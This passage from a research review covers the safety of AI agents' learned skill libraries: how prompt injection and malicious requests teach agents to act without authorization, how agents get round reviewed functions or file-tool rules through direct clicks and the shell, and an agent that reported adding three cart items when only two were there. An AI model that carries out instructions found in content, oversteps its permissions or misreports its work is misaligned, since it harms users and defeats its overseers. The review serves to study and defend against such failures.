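The low rates don't always mean the skills were safe. With OpenClaw, SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills that could apply to many tasks, but the agent never retrieved them in the new session. It might have retrieved them for a different set of tasks.

Measuring task success would have been a poor way to detect the increase in harm. Learning raised the completion rate on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and the rate of harm on malicious tasks in 17.

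Despite the paper's title, the harm Mao and colleagues measured came mostly from earlier malicious requests, not ordinary practice. When they replaced those requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Earlier malicious requests are most likely when several people share an agent or a library.

Another test varied the number of malicious tasks in two combinations. Harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, which suggests that a few are enough to increase it. The 16.0% figure is puzzling, however, because agents that didn't update their skills did almost no harm.

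### What approved work can teach

Harmful lessons can also come from legitimate requests. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in content an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. An agent should follow instructions in a document only if its user has asked it to.

In the learning phase, the user asked the agent to read a file or message and do the task described in it, then thanked the agent when it finished. A system called MetaClaw wrote text skills from twelve such conversations. In the test phase, new content contained a similar task, but the user asked only for a report or a summary. A program then checked the files and accounts for whether the agent had done the unrequested task.

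The table shows how often, in percent, agents did the task in the content before and after learning. Each number is an average over five types of task.

| Model | With permission | Same content, no permission | New content, no permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.4 → 100.0 | 1.7 → 25.0 | 1.3 → 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 → 100.0 | 11.1 → 82.8 | 4.7 → 53.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.2 → 95.6 | 11.1 → 57.8 | 11.0 → 38.5 |
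| Inkling-Small | 98.9 → 98.9 | 2.8 → 18.9 | 2.2 → 16.2 |

An admission test that repeated the approved requests would measure only the first column. Three models improved there and one stayed the same, so the skills would pass. The difference between the first two columns shows how much the user's permission affects the agent's behavior. For GPT-OSS-120B, that difference shrank from 79 points to 17.

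Wang and colleagues use the term "authorization conflation" for the mistake of learning to follow a document's instructions whether or not the user has asked for that. GPT-OSS-120B received 17 learned skills for one type of task. Seven included directions to carry out instructions found in documents, eight more included examples of doing so, and none required the user's permission.

Unauthorized actions on new content increased in 15 of the 20 pairs of model and task type and stayed at zero in some of the others. The experiments covered only short periods of learning in which every request included permission. Real users make more varied requests, but variety alone may not help. Adding twelve conversations about ordinary documents with no instructions in them hardly changed Qwen3.8-27B's rate of unauthorized actions on one task type, which went from 35.8% to 35.0%.

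### Putting safety into the test

A test can check for harm as well as success, and the experiment just described supports this. When the twelve added conversations did contain an instruction, and the user praised the agent for not following it, the rate fell from 35.0% to 5.8%. The experiment changed the conversations the agent learned from, but an admission test could use the same contrast by running each skill on the same document with and without permission.

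A warning added after learning was less effective. In another test, marking the document's text as outside content and telling the agent to act on it only with the user's permission lowered the rate at which an agent with learned skills obeyed the text from 97.5% to 47.5%. An agent without learned skills never obeyed it in that test, with or without the markers.

Mao and colleagues' method, SafeEvolve, checks skills both when they enter the library and when the agent uses them. A model rates each new skill's risk and marks unsafe passages, and a second model may delete or narrow those passages but not add text. The system favors useful, low-risk skills during retrieval and retires skills that keep turning up in harmful attempts. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. The table gives percentages for the new session with OpenClaw, averaged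 over AutoSkill and EvoSkill.

| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm done | Harmless task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw, rule-based hardening of the agent | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper, safety skills and a separate monitor | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
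| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but agents using it had a completion rate on harmless tasks almost 13 percentage points lower than agents with no protection. SecureClaw looks like the better choice, because its rate of harm was higher by only one task in 150 and its agents completed 29 more of the harmless tasks than SafeEvolve's did. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter on tasks where those skills would do damage.

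Surprisingly, selecting skills only for usefulness, as in the second row, removed more than half of the harm and gave the highest completion rate. A test for success can therefore make an agent safer when the unsafe skills also tend to fail at their tasks. Agents in that row still retrieved an unsafe skill in almost a third of tasks, so much of the risk remained in the library.

A safety test also needs a way to recognize harm, and model judges are poor at this when the harm is an unspecified side effect. In *AgentRewardBench*, only about 7% of the side effects that a GPT-4o mini judge reported were real. The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* had F1 scores of 27% to 34% for detecting side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for detecting that an agent was repeating itself.

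Judges do much better when the limits are explicit. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment. Its judge flagged all 57 attempts that all five human annotators considered violations. It also flagged 9 of the 26 attempts that most annotators considered acceptable, though at least one annotator had doubts about 8 of those 9. Such false alarms may be acceptable when deciding which skills to admit, since rejecting a good skill usually does less harm than storing a harmful one.

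Even with a perfect judge, rare harms are hard to rule out by testing. Thirty tests without harm leave an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of harm, which is far too high for a skill that can delete files or spend money. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than one use in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without harm. These numbers hold only if later tasks resemble the tests, and someone who writes instructions for an agent to find can choose a situation that nobody tested. The same warning comes from He and Yang, who write of their own method that "behavioral replay alone is not a security boundary."

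## Auditing an agent by reading its skills

Reading a skill's code can reveal harms that tests miss. For example, a function that deletes files only when the user's name is "admin" could pass a thousand tests run under other names, but someone reading the code could quickly spot the condition.

Some researchers hope that reading stored programs can make the whole agent auditable. That argument has four premises:

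1. The agent's consequential actions go through its skill library.
2. The code of a skill determines what those actions do.
3. A reviewer can understand the code.
4. The version the reviewer read is the version that runs.

Consequential actions here are those that are hard or impossible to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that reviewed skills issue:

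- coverage = actions issued by reviewed skills / all actions the agent takes

In the reviews task, the functions `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews` issue four of the five actions, so coverage is 80%. The agent itself issues the fifth, which is the message with the answer.

The missing part can be much more serious. Suppose an agent handles a complaint about a broken kettle, and a reviewer has approved all four of its functions:

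| Call | Actions | Reviewed | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_marketing_reviews()` | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| `search_reviews(...)` | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| `find_order(...)` | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| `open_return_policy()` | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| `click('Refund')` | 1 | No | No |

Reviewed functions make up four of the five calls (80% coverage) and issue nine of the ten actions (90%). But coverage of irreversible actions is zero, so if the agent opens the wrong order and clicks Refund, nothing in the reviewed code limits the damage. An auditor should therefore calculate coverage separately for consequential actions.

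Web agents usually keep all their primitive actions when they gain functions, so they can bypass the library, as the agent on Mind2Web did in most tasks. A developer could make a reviewed function, such as `issue_refund(order, amount)`, the only way to send money, but software outside the model would have to enforce this, because an agent that can click any button can also click Refund.

It is easy to overlook one of the ways an agent can change a file. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a test in Deep Agents, an open-source program for running agents. They set a rule against writing to a protected file and loaded a skill with a script that could either add up some numbers or overwrite that file. The rule stopped the agent's file-editing tool, but the script overwrote the file through the shell, where the agent runs commands. According to Deep Agents' documentation,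 such rules apply only to the file tools, so this was a gap in the configuration rather than a bug. When the researchers required approval for every shell command, they could reject the command that overwrote the file and still let the script add the numbers.

### What the code determines

The function `search_reviews` takes three arguments: the search box, the search button and the search word. A reviewer can be sure that each call types one piece of text and then clicks one element. The code contains no payment, loop or network request of its own. But the model chooses all three arguments, and the page determines what the click does. Suppose the current page also has a box for replying to a customer, with the number 812:

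```
search_reviews(757, 'Search', 'refund')
search_reviews(812, 'Publish', 'refund approved')
```

The first call searches for a word, and the second publishes a promise to a customer. Both run exactly the code that the reviewer approved.

A stricter function could find the search box by its label and take only the search word as an argument, as SkillWeaver's functions do. This would rule out the second call, but the function would work on fewer pages. Even then, the page's owner could attach a different action to a button labelled "Search". Code determines less of the result when it relies on a model to find an element or choose a branch.

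A text workflow determines much less, because the model may follow it, skip a step, or open the file and do something else. Fan and Lan (2026), in *Skillware*, distinguish a skill's written specification, a model's interpretation of it, the resulting behaviour and the task outcome, and they warn against treating the specification as evidence of the behaviour. Xia and colleagues cite a published demonstration in which Claude reads a PDF skill's instruction file. The log proves that Claude loaded the file but not that it carried out the instructions.

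Even the layout of a text skill can change what an agent does. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the skill packages for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two layouts, one with everything in a single instruction file and the other with a short main file that linked to supporting files. Automatic checks and human review were meant to ensure that both versions contained the same knowledge. The agent used an average of 1.18 of a skill's files per attempt with the first layout and 3.85 with the second. It passed 17 more of the 410 attempts with the second layout, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. A reviewer would find the same instructions in both versions and could not easily predict these differences.

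### How well people check programs

TroVE, the system that builds a small library of Python functions as it answers questions, provides the most direct evidence that stored functions help people check an agent's work. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, asked six people to judge whether programs written by a model answered questions about Wikipedia tables correctly. They chose 100 questions at random and compared three kinds of program:

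| Program | Correct judgements (%) | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Python operations only | 77 | 25.5 |
| New functions written for each question | 88 | 30.7 |
| Reusable functions from TroVE's library | 87 | 17.5 |

Both kinds of function improved accuracy by about ten points, so dividing a program into named parts seems to help even when nobody reuses them. Only reusable functions saved checkers time, probably because they could recognize a function they had already seen instead of reading a new one for every question. On the full set of 4,344 questions, TroVE's library held 11 functions, while the version that wrote new ones each time produced 537. The time saving depends on reuse, which was almost absent when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on mathematics problems.

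The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In the paper's main experiments with CodeLlama, the model answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly with any of the three methods. If the programs in the human test came from the same runs, someone who rejected every program without reading it would have been right about 80% of the time. The checkers did slightly worse than that with basic operations and five to eight points better with functions. There were also only six participants, and one did not become more accurate.

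The test measured whether people could tell that one answer was wrong. Someone reviewing a skill library has the harder job of predicting what a function will do on pages and with arguments that nobody has tried yet. Familiar names may make this worse by leading the reviewer to trust a function such as `search_reviews` without opening it, which saves time whether or not the function is safe.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The household search function that finds "pen" inside the word "open" has this kind of defect, because it looks sensible and usually works.

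Diagrams of what an agent did can help users audit it. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts the record of a finished task into a graph. Each step is a box that the user can open to see its inputs, settings and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only a chat window, a checklist of steps and the result. In one task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet but added all of them.

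With the graph, participants judged the outcome correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23 without it. They answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it. But every task contained an error, so the experiment couldn't detect false alarms, and participants would also have scored better if they had just become more suspicious. Even with the graph, they accepted a faulty result in about a third of sessions.

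*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for diagrams. Twelve employees of a technology company checked a web agent's answers using one of three summaries. When the answer was wrong, they noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had looked reasonable.

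The two results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues compared a detailed graph with much less information, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries and always made the full record available. The three summaries also covered different tasks, so task difficulty could explain part of the gap. In a later experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements with easier access to the steps. Another twelve people found errors faster with this interface, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

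Reviewers can't count on text skills to follow a standard format. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong (2026) collected recommended writing practices from 29 sources and used an automatic detector to look for violations in real skill files. More than 99% of the files had at least one, and skill authors rarely fixed them later. Many violations may be harmless, so this doesn't show that 99% of skills are hard to understand.

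Some lines also have different effects in different programs, so a reviewer has to know which program will run the skill. For example, a skill's header can include an `allowed-tools` field. In Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user first. In the Deep Agents test, the field appeared in the model's prompt but did not change what the agent could do.

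Even a reviewer who understands every skill can miss what happens when an agent combines them. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that skills can pass content to each other through files or the conversation. Yet most automatic scanners examine each skill alone. Suppose one skill saves customer reviews to a file, and another runs any commands it finds in that file. Each may be useful on its own, but together they let a customer give the agent commands by writing a review. A library of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs, too many to check by hand. This is another reason small libraries are easier to audit. SKILL-DISCO's WebArena library has 20 functions, which form 190 pairs, while the 146 functions from the offline version of Agent Skill Induction form 10,585 pairs.

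### Whether the reviewed version is the one that runs

An agent that learns may change its library after every task, so a review can be out of date within minutes. A version number helps people refer to a particular edition of a skill, but someone can change the code without changing the number.

A cryptographic hash is a better check. It is a short string calculated from the exact contents of a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The reviewer records the hash of the approved file. Before loading the skill, the agent's software calculates the hash again and refuses to load the skill if the two differ.

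This guarantee has limits:

- The hash shows that the file is the same, not that the reviewer understood it.
- An attacker who can change both the file and the recorded hash can hide the change, so the record must be somewhere the agent can't write.
- If `search_reviews` calls another function, a hash of `search_reviews` alone won't reveal a change in that other function.
- The website and the model can change while every file stays the same.

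The approval process can also fail. Xia and colleagues tested Hermes Agent, which can hold an agent's changes to its own skills until a person approves them. Pending changes did not affect the current skill, and the software rejected malformed files even after approval. But the preview did not show complete rewrites, because the preview code treated the new text as a small edit while the approval code replaced the whole file. A person could therefore approve a rewrite without seeing it, and a hash calculated after approval would match the new file even though nobody had read it.

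### Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement

*Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes a system that keeps evidence for every skill it admits to its library. The library is a graph whose nodes are skills and whose links define how they may combine. For example, a link can require one skill to finish before another starts, or specify a safer skill to use if the first one fails.

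A new skill goes through four steps:

1. The agent works on tasks, and the system logs its tool calls, their results and any changes to its memory.
2. A compiler finds a reusable sequence in a successful attempt and turns it into a program or template. It gives the skill an interface, which lists its inputs and outputs and states what must hold before and after it runs.
3. A separate verifier replays the skill on new tasks and on slightly altered ones, and checks the conditions in the interface.
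4. If the skill passes, it enters the graph with an evidence bundle.

For `search_reviews`, the interface could require that argument 757 refer to the review search box and that every review in the resulting list contain the search word. The first condition would stop the call that publishes "refund approved" from running. The second would detect a search button that no longer filters the list.

The evidence bundle contains the inputs and outputs of tool calls, the results of tests and interface checks, and the verifier version. Large outputs can be stored as hashes. The bundle also identifies the test environment and includes hashes of its other contents, so an outsider can repeat the test under the same conditions and detect later changes. The system calculates the agent's training rewards from the same evidence, so an auditor could recalculate a reward and see whether the agent earned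 it by completing the task, reusing a skill correctly or merely formatting a tool call correctly.

Huang and Huang published a small working prototype that covers only tasks with exact answers and tools that always give the same output for the same input. When the agent solves a task with a single tool call, the compiler makes a template that fills in the tool's arguments from the task. The verifier tries this template on other tasks of the same kind, then saves the individual results, the pass rate, the time and a hash of the program. The paper contains a plan for evaluating the full system but no results from that evaluation. The graph of combined skills, the altered test tasks and the protection against tampering in a real deployment are still proposals.

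Replay on a live website would be as difficult here as for EviSkill. Huang and Huang acknowledge that changing environments need recordings or statistical tests, and that evidence bundles may contain private data. An interface can also miss a harmful case if it is too weak, or reject a useful skill if it is too strict. The design depends on keeping the agent from modifying the verifier or the stored evidence.

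The design also doesn't solve the coverage problem, because the agent receives a reward for using skills from the graph but can still call tools directly. In the kettle example, the agent could still click Refund directly even if all four functions had excellent evidence bundles.

### A record of each run

An evidence bundle describes how a skill entered the library. An auditor who wants to explain a wrong refund also needs to know which skills the agent used that day. Xia and colleagues propose recording this in a Runtime Skill Bill of Materials, named after the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program.

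The record links one run to the skills that were available, the ones the agent loaded and the ones the software excluded. It gives the source and version of each skill, shows which skills loaded or called others, and connects permission decisions to the actions they allowed. For the kettle complaint, it might contain entries like these:

```
run:         4127
available:   search_reviews, find_order, issue_refund
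excluded:    issue_refund (needs a manager's account)
loaded:      find_order, version 3, hash 9f2c...
action:      click('Refund'), no skill
permission:  allowed by the general rule for clicks
```

The last two lines show that the software correctly withheld the refund function, but the general permission to click let the agent send a refund anyway. An auditor who read only the list of skills would have missed this, so a useful record has to include actions that came from no skill. The auditor could then also use the record to calculate coverage.

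The software can write this record during the run or assemble it afterwards from separate logs. Assembling it afterwards requires the logs to share identifiers for the run, the skill and its version. Even a complete record shows only that a skill was active when something happened, not that the skill caused it.

Xia and colleagues derived their architecture from 36 existing systems and 51 academic papers, but the complete record is a proposal that combines features from several of them. To see how much of the architecture already exists, they compared it with the documentation of eight agent systems. Three could connect the use of a skill to permission decisions and results, two of them only with the right settings. The event logs of Claude Code and OpenAI Codex record the skill's name but not its version, while GitHub Copilot CLI keeps the text of the skill it loaded. The other five documented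 only part of the connection. One researcher did the rating and could have missed undocumented features.

They also ran 14 checks of specific controls, eight in Deep Agents and six in Hermes. These included the shell test and the faulty preview. In Hermes, the log contained hashes of a skill before and after a change but didn't link them to the proposed change or the person's approval. The checks used fixed actions in place of a model's choices, so they are good tests of the software's controls. But they don't show how often a real agent would take the unprotected route, or whether a complete run record would help an auditor find mistakes.

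### Plans and written reasoning

Auditors can also read what the agent writes about its current task. Some agents produce a plan that the user can edit before work begins, and many models write out reasoning before each action.

An agent's written plan can contain intentions that don't appear in any stored function. Suppose a customer complains about a kettle they bought two orders ago, and the agent plans to refund their most recent order. Every function in the library could be correct, and a person reading the plan could still catch the mistake before the agent issued the refund. A reviewer who saw only the code would learn how the agent finds an order but couldn't tell why it chose this one.

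Users can also miss an agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people use a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the later test of summaries, participants particularly liked the lists of the agent's assumptions, though the researchers had written those lists by hand.

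However, the agent doesn't have to follow its plan, and its account of what it did can be wrong. In one session, the agent reported adding three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

| What the reviewer reads | What it can reveal | What binds the agent |
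|---|---|---|
| Stored function | The operations and their order on every call | The code, but only while the function runs |
| Text workflow | The recommended procedure | Nothing |
| Plan | The goal and intended steps of one task | Nothing, unless other software enforces the plan |
| Written reasoning | The stated reasons for each action | Nothing |

Reading plans also takes time on every task. At 30 seconds per plan, reviewing 1,000 tasks takes more than eight hours. Reading 20 functions for ten minutes each takes a little over three hours, and the reviewer only has to repeat it when the code changes. For routine work, reading the library is faster, but for an unusual or irreversible action, it makes sense to check the plan as well.

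A reviewer can learn more by comparing the plan with the call. If the plan is to refund the kettle and the agent calls `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=35)`, a person or a simple program can check whether order 1042 contains the kettle and whether it cost $35. Wu and colleagues' participants likewise succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the prompt, the steps and the result.

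## Proving limits on what a skill can do

Testing can show only that a function rarely deletes files in situations like those tested. If the function's code contains no operation that could delete a file, a checking program can prove within seconds that the function never will, on any page and with any arguments. But that proof covers only file deletion, and the claims people most want to prove about skills are the hardest to prove.

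### Three claims about one function

Someone who says that `search_reviews` "works" could mean any of these:

- It solves its task. The user learns how many reviews contain the word.
- It meets its contract. If it starts on the right page with the right arguments, it ends with a list of the matching reviews.
- It stays within its capabilities. Whatever the page looks like, it only types in one field and clicks one element.

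The first claim depends on what the user meant, whether the model calls the function at the right moment, and how the model counts the results. The contract doesn't depend on the user or the model, but it still depends on how the website responds. The claim about capabilities is the easiest to prove because it depends almost entirely on which operations the code contains. Proving it doesn't require a definition of success, and the same checker and list of capabilities can serve thousands of skills.

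It is also the weakest claim, because a function can stay within its capabilities while typing the word into the wrong box or doing nothing.

### A contract for `search_reviews`

A contract has a precondition P, which must hold before the skill S runs, and a postcondition Q, which must hold afterwards. Computer scientists write this as {P} S {Q}, a notation that goes back to Tony Hoare's work in 1969. With a list of capabilities added, the contract for the reviews function could look like this:

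```
search_reviews(search_box_id, search_button_id, search_term)

precondition:   the reviews page is open
                search_box_id is the review search box
                search_button_id is its Search button
postcondition:  the page lists all reviews that contain
                search_term, and no others
                nothing else on the site has changed
capabilities:   fill one field, click one element
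                no files, shell commands or network
                requests of its own
```

A checker that sees only the code can settle some of this.

| Part of the contract | Can a checker settle it from the code? |
|---|---|
| The function fills one field, clicks one element and does nothing else | Yes |
| The text it types is `search_term` | Yes |
| `search_box_id` is the review search box | No, because the caller supplies the number. Software can look at the page before the call |
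| Every review in the list contains the word | No, but software can look at the page after the call |
| No matching review is missing | No. This depends on the shop's database and its search program |
| Nothing else on the site has changed | No. This depends on what the click does |

To prove the last two parts, the checker would need a model of the website, meaning a set of rules for how each action changes it. The robot planner STRIPS had rules of this kind. For the search, two would be enough:

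```
fill(search_box, w)    ->  search_box contains w
click(search_button)   ->  the page lists exactly the reviews
                           that contain the text in search_box,
                           and nothing else changes
```

With these rules and the precondition, the proof takes two steps. However, it applies only to the model of the shop. If the real shop began to show only last month's reviews, the proof would still be valid, but the agent would report too low a count.

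On a website, a click can search, publish a reply or issue a refund, so it is hard to judge the possible harm from a capability list that only names the elements a skill may click. The list would be more useful if it named effects, such as "may read reviews" or "may refund up to $50", but then each click would have to be matched to its effect. Scripts are easier to limit because reading a file and sending a network request are different operations in the programming language.

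*ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a system for web agents, checks contracts by running the skill. A model turns its draft of a skill into a structure with a goal, preconditions, steps, postconditions, recovery rules and a rule for when to stop. Each step names the page element, the action, its arguments and what should be true afterwards. Ordinary software checks these conditions against the page's address, its text and the values in its forms. When a step fails, the software returns the step number and an error code. If a shop renamed its Search button "Find", the code would be `NOT_FOUND`, and the system would replace only the description of the button. The system accepts a repair only if the repair raises a score that rewards success and penalizes extra actions and large edits.

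Lu and colleagues report that these repaired skills helped on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, where unrepaired skills written by the same models failed. But a passed check shows only that the contract held on that run, and the contract's conditions can be too weak. For example, the template for a click requires the page or its address to change, and the call from the last section that publishes "refund approved" to a customer would meet that condition.

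### How a checker can cover every run

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can work out exactly what every other program will do. A checker can still give useful answers if it errs in only one direction. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, does this by running a program on summaries of values instead of real values. A number might become "between 0 and 100", and a web address might become "any page on this site".

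Suppose a skill that saves reviews to a file contains these lines:

```
if user == 'admin':
    delete(old_reports)
if debug:
    upload(reviews)
save(reviews)
```

The user's identity and the value of `debug` aren't known when the checker runs, so it follows every branch and collects the effects: deleting files, sending data and writing a file. For a loop, it repeats the calculation until the summary stops changing.

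Let E be the set of effects that the skill can have in any real run, Ê the set the checker computes, and D the set the skill declares. The checker is sound if it never leaves out a real effect:

- E ⊆ Ê

If the checker then finds that Ê ⊆ D, then E ⊆ D, so no run can exceed the declaration. If Ê contains something outside D, the skill may or may not exceed the declaration. In the example, the developer might have turned `debug` off for good, so the upload could never happen, and the checker would reject a harmless skill.

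Soundness also holds only within the checker's model of the language and the machine. If that model omits the clipboard, a skill could copy a password there without breaking any of the checker's rules.

### SkillFortify

In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) applies this method to skill packages. His program, SkillFortify, distinguishes eight resources: files, the network, environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. A skill has one of four levels of access to each resource, ordered none < read < write < admin.

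SkillFortify infers the levels from the contents of the package. A web address implies at least read access to the network, a command that sends data implies write access, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. It then compares the inferred level I(r) for each resource r with the declared level D(r):

- violations = {r : I(r) > D(r)}

If the review-saving package declares only write access to files, its declared network level is "none". SkillFortify infers a network level of "write" from the upload line and reports a violation. If a package declares no access levels, SkillFortify has nothing to compare the inferred levels with, and OpenClaw's public marketplace does not require a declaration.

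The main theorem is that if SkillFortify reports no violation, no operation in the skill's code exceeds the declared capabilities. The proof is that the access an operation needs is at most I(r), because the rules never underestimate it, and I(r) is at most D(r), because there was no violation.

The first part covers only operations that SkillFortify extracts from the files. The tool looks for commands, addresses, environment variables and blocks of code, but does not trace the order in which the code runs. If a script assembles a command from fragments or reads an address from a file, SkillFortify doesn't extract the resulting operation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bhardwaj states this limit explicitly and contrasts SkillFortify with Astrée, an analyzer that proved the absence of runtime errors in Airbus A380 flight software. The property Astrée proves depends on the program text,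 while SkillFortify's depends on a list of known behaviors that can never be complete.

By a further theorem, a running skill cannot exceed its declared capabilities if a sandbox (software that confines a program) checks every action against them. SkillFortify has no such sandbox, and Bhardwaj presents the theorem as a specification for a future one. The theorem largely restates what that sandbox would have to do.

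In a test on 540 artificial skills, the program flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones (92.6%) and none of the 270 harmless ones. Twelve of the 20 misses involved deceptive names, such as a public skill with the same name as a company's private one, which can't be detected from the skill's own files.

These results provide little evidence about the theorem. Every detection came from a list of suspicious text patterns, and the analysis of how data flows through a skill found nothing that the patterns had missed. Many of the patterns and the malicious test skills come from the same known attacks, so the detection rate for new attacks is probably lower. There were no false alarms partly because a generator wrote the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious. Real skills often run other programs and use the network for good reasons, and Bhardwaj accepts that they would be a harder test.

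### Proofs that travel with the skill

SkillFortify's theorem covers code that comes with a skill but not the actions the model takes on its own. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, May 2026) proposes three layers of checks to cover both.

The first layer is abstract interpretation of the skill's scripts, which handles hidden operations more cautiously than SkillFortify does. If a script runs code that it generates at run time, the checker treats the script as capable of anything, and the skill fails the check.

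The second layer limits the model's calls with refinement types. An ordinary type might require the amount of a refund to be a number. A refinement type adds a condition, such as a number between 0 and 50. In the proposal, the function that carries out the model's calls accepts only this type:

- {e : call | capability(e) ∈ D}

The model chooses its calls while the agent is running, so no checker can inspect them in advance. A type checker can still prove that every call must pass a capability check before it reaches the outside world. An agent that has read a malicious web page may try to make a payment, but a skill without the payment capability can't make one.

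The third layer uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or shows that there are none. It looks for a session of up to about 100 calls in which something in the world changes without an approved call for it in the log. If the solver finds no such session, none up to that length exists in the model.

The skill's author then packages the skill with the results of the three checks and a signed statement containing their hashes. Before loading the skill, the agent's software repeats the checks and compares the results. Metere's design is based on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In Necula's design, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program of their own, so they don't have to trust the supplier. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding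 one, whereas in Metere's design the recipient repeats the same checks the author ran. If the analyzer misses an effect when the author runs it, it will miss the same effect when the recipient does.

The software that comes with the paper is simpler than the proposal:

| Layer | Tools in the proposal | Default software |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Program analyzers such as Semgrep and CodeQL | A search for text patterns |
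| The model's calls | A type checker | A check during the run that raises an error |
| Sessions | The solver Z3 | A search through every possible sequence of calls |

A search for text patterns can't be sound in general, because the same operation can be written in many forms. The search through sequences would have to cover (D + 1)ᴷ of them for D capabilities and K calls. In the paper's example, with three capabilities and 100 calls, that is about 10⁶⁰ sequences, far too many to search.

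The evidence is 53 small tests of the software, all of which pass, and one worked example. In the example, a skill that summarizes web pages had declared network access and file reading, and the analysis found that its script also wrote to a cache. This is a realistic and useful finding. But the paper reports no error rates on a collection of skills, and it attributes the example's results to Semgrep and Z3, which the default software doesn't use.

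The proof that combines the layers also has a gap. Under Metere's definition of containment, a request for an undeclared capability is a breach even if the software refuses it. The second layer stops such requests from taking effect but can't stop the model from making them, so the proof doesn't establish containment under this definition. Counting only actions that take effect would fix the definition.

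Metere is a consultant whose firm, Metere Consulting, distributes the software. Much of the paper's discussion is an argument that organizations without such proofs will pay more for audits, insurance and security incidents.

### Instructions that no type checker reads

Many skill packages combine scripts with plain-language instructions. Suppose a package for handling complaints contains a harmless script for finding orders and this sentence in its `SKILL.md` file: "If the customer sounds upset, open the order and click Refund." A checker could prove that the script only reads orders, but the sentence could still lead the agent to give away money. Bhardwaj's guarantee excludes whatever a model does in response to such text.

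Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between code and written instructions in terms of sandboxing. Code can run in a container that blocks access to files or the network. Written instructions are constrained only by the model's tendency to follow some text and not other text, and outsiders can bypass that constraint with prompt injection.

A model can partly solve this by turning the prose into a form that software can search. In *From Skill Text to Skill Structure*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert each instruction file into a record with three levels: when to use the skill, the phases of its work, and the individual actions with the resources they touch. In the refund example, the record should list clicking Refund as an action that affects an order. People checked 100 of these records and judged 83% to be supported by the original text.

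The researchers tested whether the records help the model DeepSeek-V3.2 recognize six kinds of risk, including data leaks, destructive actions and access to passwords, in 252 public skills. The table gives averages over the six kinds of risk.

| What the model read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction file | 0.828 | 0.283 | 0.409 |
| The structured record | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.422 |
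| Both | 0.884 | 0.382 | 0.509 |

The gain of 0.10 in F1 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15), but it may overstate how much the records help. Three other models chose the correct labels after reading both the files and the records, so a risk that stood out in the records was more likely to count as real. Even with both sources, the model found only 38% of the labeled risks, so a package that passes this check could easily still contain one. The records also can't show actions that a skill puts together only when it runs.

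A rule from Badhe and colleagues avoids interpreting the prose. A skill may start only if every tool it declares is on the list of tools permitted in the current situation:

- declared tools ⊆ permitted tools

Under this rule, if the complaints package declared the refund tool, it could not start in a session without refund rights. If it did not declare the tool, the rule would let it start, and another safeguard would have to block the click.

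### Enforcement while the skill runs

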